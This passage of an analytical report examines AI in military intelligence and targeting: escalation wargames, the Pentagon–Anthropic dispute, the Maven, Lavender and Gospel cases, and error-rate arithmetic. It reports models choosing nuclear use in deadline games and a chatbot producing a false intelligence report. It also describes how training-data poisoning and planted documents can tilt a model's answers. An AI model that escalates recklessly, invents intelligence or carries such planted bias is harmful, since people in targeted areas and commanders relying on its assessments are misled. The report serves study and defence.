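The design of the test seems to matter more than the age of the model. GPT-5.2 was tested in both 2026 studies, and it recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its benchmark answers but used nuclear weapons in all eight of Payne's deadline games. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so even the latest figures may not describe the systems a staff now uses.

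Users can also easily change a model's behaviour. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 games with a small model, Mistral 7B. An instruction to consider ways to de-escalate before acting added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 and cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers almost to zero cut the score by 48 per cent.

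Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result partly supports them, because 50 words can halve the model's leaning toward escalation, so that leaning is not fixed. But an officer who writes "we must not look weak" may unintentionally push the model the other way just as easily. The researchers also measured only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their aims, and a country that never escalates may lose.

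### Would the same model advise a staff in the same way?

These studies can't answer that, because none of them observed a staff taking a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues describe their own multiple-choice format as "not an approximation of use". When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it 19 per cent of the time in crises and 39 per cent elsewhere. In arms control, every model that rejected the listed answers proposed conditional cooperation, as a diplomat might have.

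A model that helps with the convoy would also have a different job from the one in the games, where it plays a national leader and its choice takes effect. On a staff, it might summarise a report or draft three options for officers to debate. Its instructions, documents and tools would differ too, and any of these could strengthen or weaken a leaning.

The closest thing to direct evidence is the Army War College exercise on a Chinese cyberattack, in which the AI's first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students settled on. This is only one case with an old model, but it suggests that a model's leaning can reach a staff through its advice, and that the staff can reject it.

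The simulations give a force good reason to test whether its own system answers differently under a deadline, depending on the country involved, or when asked the same question twice, but they don't measure how much more likely the system makes a strike on the convoy.

### How a supplier could shape the answers

The company that makes a model chooses its training data, then trains it further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. In the 2024 games, GPT-4 never launched a nuclear attack, while GPT-4-Base, which lacked this further training, did so frequently. This suggests how much the further training can matter, although GPT-4-Base also received less information about earlier turns. Payne suspects that similar training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines, but can't prove it without access to OpenAI's methods.

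Suppliers can also add standing instructions that the user never sees, block certain requests or replace the model with a new version, and each could affect an assessment. A model that refuses to discuss weapons would leave strikes off its list of options. An update that made a model slightly more cautious might move a mention of possible children from the last line of a summary to the first. That could be an improvement, but the analyst wouldn't know why the reports had changed.

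Changes like this have happened to public chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed both problems quickly because the answers were strange, but they would have been much slower to notice a model that called ambiguous trucks "military" 5 per cent more often.

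A supplier's terms of use can forbid a customer to use a model for some purpose, but the model's answers stay the same unless the supplier also trains it to refuse or installs a filter.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

This distinction matters in the dispute over Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The two sides later disputed Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, because the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes.

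Both positions have merit. Elected governments and courts decide what an army may lawfully do, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask for a company's approval. But the law may allow uses for which a model isn't reliable enough, and the model's maker may be the first to know that. A company is also generally free to decline work it objects to.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two legal powers, so the case went to two courts, which reached different results. In August a federal judge in California found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25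 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further challenge.

The accounts of these rulings don't describe any assessment that Claude's training, Anthropic's limits or an update changed. The appeals court decided whether the Pentagon had grounds to see a risk, which doesn't require showing that the harm had already happened. The two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude also have little to do with judging what is in a convoy abroad. So the dispute shows that a supplier and a military customer can come into conflict over control of a model, but it isn't evidence that a supplier has tilted an assessment.

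Removing a supplier can change the advice. Jensen and colleagues compared the eight models in pairs on the nuclear benchmark, and 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly in how they answered the crisis questions. A headquarters that replaces Claude with another model will almost certainly get different leanings, whatever the reason for the switch.

### What an enemy could plant

An enemy can try to corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or plant false documents where a system will find them when it searches for an answer. Poisoned training data could affect everyone who uses the model for as long as they use it. Planted documents affect only the people whose searches find them, but they are easier to produce and can be about current events, such as this week's convoy.

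In October 2025 Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 corrupted training documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in models of several sizes, and that the number needed didn't rise with model size. This suggests that the huge volume of training data is a poor defence, although developers once hoped it would dilute any corrupted documents. The fault only made the models produce gibberish, and even the largest model was small by commercial standards, so the experiment doesn't show that an enemy could lastingly bias a current model's answers about, say, which side shells civilians.

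The best-documented case of planted content is a pro-Russian network of websites called Pravda, which publishes millions of articles a year that few people seem to read. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year found that only about 5 per cent of answers from four chatbots repeated such claims, and 8 per cent cited the network. NewsGuard's figure is closer to a worst case because the company picked claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts invited the false answer.

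The Harvard study also found that chatbots cited the network mostly when few reliable sources covered the topic. This is a problem for military analysts because their questions can be very specific. Thousands of journalists have written about the war in Ukraine, but perhaps none has written about a particular valley road on a particular evening. If an enemy posted six messages about ammunition trucks on that road, a search of public sources might find nothing else, and the posts could look like reports from six different witnesses.

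A system that reads only a force's own classified reports is harder to influence this way, though an enemy can still send false radio messages or park decoys where a drone will film them. Armies used such tricks to deceive people long before AI, and the striped Russian vehicles in Ukraine are meant to deceive software.

Planted material is not known to have changed a military assessment in any of the documented cases. That is fairly weak reassurance, because the victim of a successful deception may never find out, and a force that did would have good reason to keep quiet.

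### Models trained to political requirements

A government can also tilt its own models. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules don't cover systems closed to the public, so a military developer could in principle ignore them. But developing a model from scratch is expensive, and an army that adapts a public one may inherit its political training. The research firm Recorded Future warned in a 2025 report on China's military intelligence that models built to follow Communist Party ideology could make analysis less objective.

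The danger is greatest on subjects where the Chinese Communist Party has an official position. If a Chinese analyst asks how the people of Taiwan would respond to a landing, and the model has learned to say that they want unification, the assessment might wrongly predict little resistance, and leaders could launch an invasion because of it. Officers who tell leaders what they want to hear could cause the same error without a model. But a model could make it worse by giving the official view to every analyst, including those who would privately have disagreed.

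CAISI, an American government testing centre, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's public models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. CAISI belongs to a rival government, so its choice of narratives deserves some scrutiny. No public evidence shows how such a model has affected a Chinese intelligence assessment.

Chinese models can also lean different ways despite their political training. Of the models tested on the nuclear benchmark, GLM and DeepSeek, both Chinese, recommended nuclear options most often, and ERNIE, also Chinese, recommended them least often.

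Other governments have political requirements too. A July 2025 order by President Trump told US agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Those are reasonable aims for an intelligence tool, but officials have to decide what counts as neutral, and a supplier who wants the contract has a reason to guess which answers they would like.

### How an analyst could tell them apart

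Suppose an analyst notices that the system calls almost every ambiguous convoy a supply column. A bias from training, an update or a planted document could each cause this pattern, but tests would give different results for each.

| Source of the tilt | When it appears | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's training | With or without documents, in every version | Change the country or the order of the options, and ask a different model |
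| A supplier's change | After a particular date | Put the same saved questions to the old and new versions |
| Planted documents | Only when the search finds them | Trace the claim to its origin, then ask again without those documents |
| Poisoned training data | Possibly only in situations the enemy chose | Compare with a model trained on different data |

The analyst can start by turning off the search and giving the system only the observation post's report. If the answer changes to "unclear", the problem is probably in the retrieved documents, and the analyst can read those next. Analysts are well placed to do this because they already judge sources as part of their job.

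If the answer stays the same, the analyst can swap details that shouldn't matter. Changing the name of the country while keeping every fact about the trucks would show whether the model treats one country's convoys as more threatening. A difference could come from bias, or from one of the two armies really moving its ammunition in covered civilian trucks, and the analyst would know to ask which.

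Detecting a supplier's change takes more work than one person can do at a desk, because answers vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose the old version recommends a strike in 20 per cent of runs and the new one in 30 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, a tester needs about this many runs of each version:

7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

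The 7.84 comes from the chosen 80 and 5 per cent. Software can do 290 runs in minutes, but only if someone saved the questions and still has access to the old version. A positive result would show that the answers had changed, but not whether anyone intended the change.

Poisoned training data is the hardest kind of tampering to find. An enemy who wanted to protect one kind of vehicle would have no reason to change the model's answers about anything else, so the model could pass every ordinary test. Even if an analyst found the fault, it might look exactly like an accidental gap in the training data. The force could stop using the model for that task in either case, but it would want to know whether the fault was deliberate, because an enemy who had poisoned one model's data might have poisoned the replacement's too.

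## What happened in the known wartime cases?

Three wartime cases are the best known. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false report that an analyst had written with AI. On 28 February 2026, a missile that was almost certainly American hit a school in Iran. In the war that began in October 2023, Israel used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to find targets in Gaza. Nobody has shown that an enemy or a supplier tampered with the software in any of these cases. Governments have published very little about what AI did in them. Most of the details come from officials and soldiers who spoke to reporters anonymously, and some of their accounts conflict.

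### The Chinese ship

CNN revealed the near-boarding on 18 September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) draws on four anonymous sources to describe an intelligence report that circulated that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) is the fullest summary of CNN's account. The middle column of this table is an inference, because the sources described what people did but not what they were thinking.

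| What happened, according to CNN | Effect on the assessment | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A US Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence on its cargo manifest | Interpretation: the cargo became nuclear components | What the analyst asked, and which chatbot answered |
| The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts | Interpretation: mixed sources produced a single answer | Which passages, if any, pointed to nuclear components |
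| The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report | Confidence: an unchecked answer looked like a finished product | Whether the report mentioned AI or gave a confidence level |
| The report circulated within the military | Risk salience: a nuclear shipment stood out | Who read it, and whether anyone objected |
| Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board | Options: interception became the plan | Whether commanders considered following the ship instead |
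| Officials examined the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation | Confidence: it collapsed | What made them look |

The chatbot could have gone wrong in several ways. A model might assume the more alarming use of an ambiguous item on a manifest. Vacuum pumps, for example, are used both to freeze-dry food and to enrich uranium. It might also attach a true fact about one ship to another, or invent the cargo. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes a technology site that blamed a "hallucinating AI", but that is only one possibility. CNN couldn't find out whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. If it was a public service, the analyst may also have given it secret intercepts, which would be a serious breach.

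Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the episode an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has said how much the analyst checked. The description fits the people who planned the boarding less well, because officials seem to have learned only at the last moment that AI had helped write the report. Until then they were trusting a colleague's work in a familiar format. The experiments on deference to AI told participants when advice came from a machine, so they would not have captured this kind of trust.

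Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for such an officer to feel confident while seeing less of the sources. An analyst without a chatbot could have misread the same manifest, but would have had to write down a reason for thinking the cargo was nuclear, and might have noticed while trying that there wasn't one.

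Newspaper reports about the ship all rely on CNN's account, and retellings have already changed the story. In the CNN passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials dug into the report and found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst found it. Feng attributes the phrase "entirely false" to more than one CNN source, but only one person used it. The same person said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said planes were in the air, but one person made both claims.

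There is no official account to compare this account with. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN. CENTCOM did not immediately comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not say what the ship was really carrying or where it was going.

The check worked, since nobody boarded the ship, but it came late, after the aircraft had taken off. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different AI tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the tools' output. If a rule required someone to look at the sources, the next false report would probably be caught too, but it might not be if this check happened only because a sceptical officer was on duty.

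### The school in Minab

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on the first day of the war. Sources disagree about the exact toll. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 dead, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's figures imply 36 adult deaths, compared with 14 in the Iranian count, so the lower total can't just be an incomplete version of the same list.

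The United States was almost certainly responsible. Cohen's sources said the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated within a week that the United States had hit the school. The government has not formally accepted this. President Trump said in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but he also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

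The evidence for outdated data is strong. The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, or possibly inside its grounds, and American records listed the building as a naval facility. The Washington Post (2026) established from satellite images that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and left a note in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. But the tool wasn't connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

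The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the entrances and play area were already there, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Someone must also have failed to recognise what the imagery showed, or trusted the label without looking closely.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the platform for developing targets contained alerts for staff to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources are unnamed, but their claim matters a great deal for any judgement about AI because, if true, the system displayed the uncertainty and people chose to go ahead. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using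 outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law requires whatever software a force uses.

### What Maven did and didn't do

Maven helped to select targets throughout the campaign, but its role in the choice of this particular building is disputed.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on interviews with former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who said that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. A fixed military compound would normally come from a list that analysts have built over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. On this account, people made the mistake years before Maven was involved. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the mistake, because comparing new and old images would have revealed the walls and entrance, and even Iranian business listings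 included the school.

By autumn, some reports suggested otherwise. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan's headline goes much too far, since the review apparently lists four causes and the Pentagon has published none of it.

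The two sets of reports may be compatible. If the target list already called the building a naval facility, Maven could have drawn on the list, ranked the building highly and recommended it. The software would then have passed on a human error. Nobody has established whether Maven made the strike more likely. Staff working from the same list by hand might have hit the school on the same morning, or reached it two weeks later, after someone had looked at a new photograph. Maven's logs might help settle this by showing why the site ranked where it did and how long anyone spent on it.

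The evidence against Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, is weaker still. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) wrote in March that Claude does not directly create targets. Even if The Decoder is right, its report doesn't show that the school was one of those targets. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but his statement doesn't show what information that person had on the screen.

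Palantir has since upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, Keating reports. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) adds that CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. A second review could catch an old date or a missing photograph, but it would have caught the 2019 note only if Maven could search the tool that held it. If commanders bypassed the earlier warnings because they were in a hurry, they could bypass new ones too. No published test shows how well the upgrade works.

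### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon announced a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside CENTCOM. The general submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and CENTCOM has held it since. Cohen also found that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment, which draws on all the available intelligence. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, almost always carry out this stage after a notable strike. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at once. The source also said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them.

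Congress has mostly asked questions. More than 120 Democratic members wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March about the use of AI in the strikes. Military Times quotes one question from lawmakers: "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" In July, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account of what went wrong. Witnesses at a hearing on 16 September warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

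In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. The UN mission did publish its conclusion that there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. "Grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

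### Lavender and Gospel

The reports from Gaza describe how a force worked for weeks, rather than one isolated mistake. The Gospel system recommends buildings to strike, and the Lavender system marks people. Israel has been fairly open in general about using AI to find targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of its armed forces, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

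Most of the public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, for an April 2024 article. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The clues included sharing a chat group with a known militant and changing phones often. Early in the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

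The officers said that staff often acted as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking the target's sex would reveal the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother.

According to the same officers, the army knew from a manual check of several hundred names that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If the check covered 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could have been anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent. The check also compared Lavender with the judgement of Israeli intelligence, which makes mistakes of its own. At a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been misidentified. Israel did not bomb everyone on the list, so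 this is not an estimate of how many people it killed by mistake. The error rate also varied. The officers said that commanders changed the score needed to count as a militant, and that with a broader definition the system began to pick out police and civil defence workers.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that striking it would be lawful.

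Later reporting undermines parts of both versions. The Guardian found a 2023 lecture in which the head of an AI team in Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. That is hard to reconcile with the military's denial, though the speaker also said that officers made the decisions. In December 2024 an Israeli intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer had to sign off on every recommendation. The military said its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

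Much of this disagreement is about how carefully people checked. An officer could meet a sign-off requirement after 20 seconds of attention or after an hour, and practice may have differed between units and changed during the war. The officers' account is the only known source for both the 20 seconds and the 10 per cent, so these figures remain allegations, though they are detailed and come from people who said they had used the system.

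The resulting deaths also cannot all be attributed to Lavender. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike. People set that limit, and it would have applied whether or not the target had been correctly identified as a militant.

### How often does this happen?

These cases became public because something went wrong or because insiders were troubled enough to talk, so no one can tell from them how often AI makes an assessment worse or better.

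Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). We can't calculate an error rate from the one strike that hit a school, which is 0.007 per cent of the total, because nobody has published a check of the others. If one strike in a thousand rested on a serious mistake, there would have been 13 or 14 such mistakes, and if it was one in a hundred, 135. The public might know about the same few cases either way, since a strike on a school full of children attracts far more attention than a strike on a warehouse wrongly labelled a missile store.

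Successes are even harder to see. If the software had detected the play area in Minab on 27 February and a planner had taken the school off the list, no reporter would have heard of it, and Minab would not be a known case. The Chinese ship would not be a known case either if the analyst had spotted the chatbot's mistake before sending the report.

A fair judgement also needs a comparison with people working without AI. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI could speed up such errors if it merely copies how militaries already work. He also thinks a force can't tell whether its tools help unless it checks the results afterwards.

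To find out, a force would have to investigate strikes chosen at random, including those that seemed to go well. If investigators examined 300 of the 13,500 strikes and found no serious mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 1 per cent, but that could still mean serious mistakes in as many as about 135 strikes.

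## Why can a shift in an assessment change an operation?

A commander has to turn an estimate of likelihood into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to board a ship. A small shift in the estimate can change that decision if it crosses the decision threshold, the likelihood at which a force acts. Suppose the commander will order a boarding once the staff put the chance that the ship is carrying weapons parts at 70 per cent. If an AI summary raises their estimate from 40 to 65 per cent, the commander doesn't order the boarding. If it raises the estimate from 65 to 75 per cent, the commander does, although the shift is less than half as large.

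### Where the line lies

The commander's threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. On a simple account, boarding makes sense when

chance of weapons parts × harm of letting them through > chance of no weapons parts × harm of a wrong boarding

which rearranges to

threshold = harm of a wrong boarding / (harm of a wrong boarding + harm of letting the parts through)

A commander who rates the harm of a wrong boarding at 7 and of a missed cargo at 3 should board when the probability that the ship is carrying the cargo is above 7/(7+3), or 70 per cent. Few commanders write such numbers down, and many would struggle to say whether their own threshold was nearer 60 or 80 per cent, but they all have to stop waiting for more evidence at some point.

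AI can therefore affect the decision without changing the estimate. If the briefing barely mentions how the ship's government would react, the commander might rate a wrong boarding at 3 instead of 7. The threshold then falls to 50 per cent, and an estimate of 65 per cent is enough. The list of options can also affect the decision. Following the ship to port might be worth doing at 30 per cent, because it does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but the commander may not consider it unless someone suggests it. A commander who knows that the 75 per cent estimate rests on one doubtful source may ask for another look before sending anyone.

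Most shifts in an assessment don't change the operation. Suppose a system adds ten points to every estimate, and the estimates for 200 ships would otherwise be spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Only the ships between 60 and 70 per cent would cross the threshold for boarding, so the error would lead to about 20 extra boardings and make no difference to the other 180 ships. In practice the share of ships affected would probably be higher, because staff don't usually bring a commander cases with very low estimates.

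Some errors are large enough to push an estimate from well below the threshold for action to above it. Counting one report twice raised the estimated probability that the convoy was carrying ammunition from 40 to 80 per cent. A correction can lower an estimate again, but it stops the operation only if someone makes it before the force acts, as officials did with the Chinese ship.

### Fifty targets a day

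The total harm from errors depends on how many decisions a force makes. To show the difference in scale, Shereshevsky imagines a human process that identifies 100 targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 5 per cent of the targets are wrong in both cases, a year's mistakes come to:

- Human process: 100 × 0.05 = 5
- AI system: 50 × 365 × 0.05 ≈ 910

To get back to five mistakes a year, the AI system would need an error rate of about 0.03 per cent, or one in 3,650.

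The invented figures are not far from one estimate for Israel. In OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), Tal Mimran, who writes on AI and the law of war, says that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. He thinks Gospel and its associated systems can suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days, which would be 50 to 120 times as fast.

A force might reject some of the 910 wrong proposals and never act on others. It is also a simplification to assume that the software and the officers have the same error rate. The software could be more accurate, but officers who can find only 100 targets will probably choose the ones they are surest of, and the ten-thousandth target on a longer list may well rest on weaker evidence than the tenth.

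### Twenty-nine minutes

More targets leave less time for each. US forces hit around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to a commentary from CISS, a think tank in Islamabad. Suppose 20 people had to review them, about as many as the 18th Airborne Corps used for targeting in its exercises with Maven:

20 reviewers × 24 hours × 60 minutes / 1,000 targets ≈ 29 minutes per target

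That assumes all 20 reviewers worked around the clock. If they worked in two 12-hour shifts, each target would get 14 minutes. The real number of reviewers isn't public, and staff may have reviewed many fixed targets long before the war, so this is not an estimate of what happened in Iran. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) gives a much higher rate, saying CENTCOM claimed to be generating 1,000 targets per hour. At that rate, 20 reviewers working at once would have 72 seconds for each. But generating a target is not the same as hitting it, and the hourly figure could be a mistake for the daily one.

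The time available determines which checks are possible. Opening the latest satellite picture might take five minutes, while finding out who uses a building might take a day. Reviewers can spend more time on some targets than others. If 900 of the 1,000 targets are straightforward and get ten minutes each, the 20 reviewers can spend more than three hours on each of the others. But it is hard to know which targets need the extra time. The school in Minab would have looked straightforward, because American records listed it as a naval facility.

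Sometimes the enemy sets the pace. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini give nuclear early warning as a case where time is inherently short. But a force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day when it could have taken a week has created its own shortage of time. CISS reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI had reduced processes that once took "hours and sometimes even days" to seconds. Staff could spend the time they save on checking. At 100 targets a day, the same 20 reviewers would have nearly five hours for each target.

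### Three checks of one output

Armed forces try to catch errors by having several people approve a target. Suppose an analyst, a senior analyst and an operations officer each miss 10 per cent of wrong targets. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

If all three rely on the same AI output, they may all miss the same targets, and up to 10 per cent could get through. The table applies both figures to the wrong targets from the earlier calculation.

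| | 100 targets a year | 50 targets a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong targets proposed | 5 | about 910 |
| Wrong targets approved, independent checks | 0.005 | about 1 |
| Wrong targets approved, fully shared error | 0.5 | about 91 |

A force would approve one wrong target every 200 years if it had few targets and independent checks, but one every four days if it had many targets and its checks shared a source of error.

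Partial overlap is nearly as harmful. If only half of each person's misses come from the shared output and the rest are independent, about 5 per cent of wrong targets would still pass all three checks, 50 times as many as with independent checks. A fourth reviewer who reads the same paragraph would hardly help.

Several signatures may also suggest that more people have checked a fact than actually have. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. An error in classification can go unnoticed even when the other work is done carefully. A lawyer who reads that a building is an ammunition depot and approves a strike on that basis has assessed the law correctly, but hasn't checked whether the building is a depot. A weapons specialist who picks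 a bomb for the roof hasn't checked either, so the two of them might miss nearly all errors of this kind.

### Restraint when every strike is lawful

Two Israeli law professors, Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, argue that a larger supply of targets could make a war more destructive even if the checks caught every mistake. Their argument starts from the law of war, which forbids some attacks, such as deliberately targeting civilians, and permits others, but generally does not oblige anyone to attack. For example, a soldier may lawfully either shoot an enemy soldier who poses no immediate danger or let him go.

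In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky describe the harm that the law allows as a ceiling and the harm that forces actually do as a floor. They consider the gap between the two essential to making war more humane. Forces may stay below the ceiling out of compassion or hope of a later reconciliation, but Shereshevsky adds that some do so only because they lack the capacity to attack every lawful target. A system that finds 50 targets a day removes part of that limit, so the harm done rises towards what the law allows.

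Even if every strike is lawful, the total number of civilians killed can keep rising. Suppose a force expects each strike to kill one civilian, and every target is important enough to justify that. Increasing the number of strikes from 100 to 18,250 a year would raise civilian deaths from about 100 to about 18,250. The increase wouldn't make any of the strikes less lawful, because commanders normally weigh civilian harm against military advantage one attack at a time.

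Shany and Shereshevsky first used the gap to argue against fully autonomous weapons, which could attack every lawful target they found. In 2025 they thought this argument generally did not apply to decision-support systems, because a person could still decline to strike. "Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War" (in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law*, 2026) makes a newer argument, about the number of targets. An officer can still refuse any one target, but the army no longer runs out of targets and has to pause.

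In earlier conflicts, Israel's air force ran out of targets after a few weeks, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The stock of targets ran low again after October 2023. The NZ Herald, citing two people, reports that AI refilled it quickly enough for the campaign to continue without interruption. RUSI also urges caution about claims made for AI targeting systems.

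The argument applies only when a shortage of targets limits a force's strikes. A force with plenty of targets but only enough aircraft for 300 strikes a day will still make 300 strikes if software finds more targets. It might do less harm, because it could pick targets further from civilians. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory, without data. He leaves open whether destruction would fall much without these systems in an urban war between bitter enemies, or whether armies would strike as widely as human capacity allowed. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Shany and Shereshevsky also list other possible reasons for the high death toll in Gaza, including a desire for vengeance, loose interpretations of the law and militants' presence among civilians.

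One possible response is to presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if its civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. This would restrain individual strikes, but a very large number of strikes just below the limit could still do enormous harm. The limit might also encourage the defender to move more fighters into apartment blocks.

### Misreading another state

Unlike an assessment of what is in a truck, an assessment of a rival state's intentions can change what is being assessed, because the rival sees how the first state reacts. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, point out that judgements about threats and an adversary's likely actions are fundamental to decisions about going to war. They add that companies have reportedly already tested systems for predicting acts of aggression.

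Suppose two neighbouring countries each estimate a 20 per cent chance that the other is planning an attack, and each will mobilise its army if its estimate reaches 30 per cent. Neither is planning an attack. The northern country's software misreads a southern exercise, which raises the northern estimate to 35 per cent, and the north mobilises.

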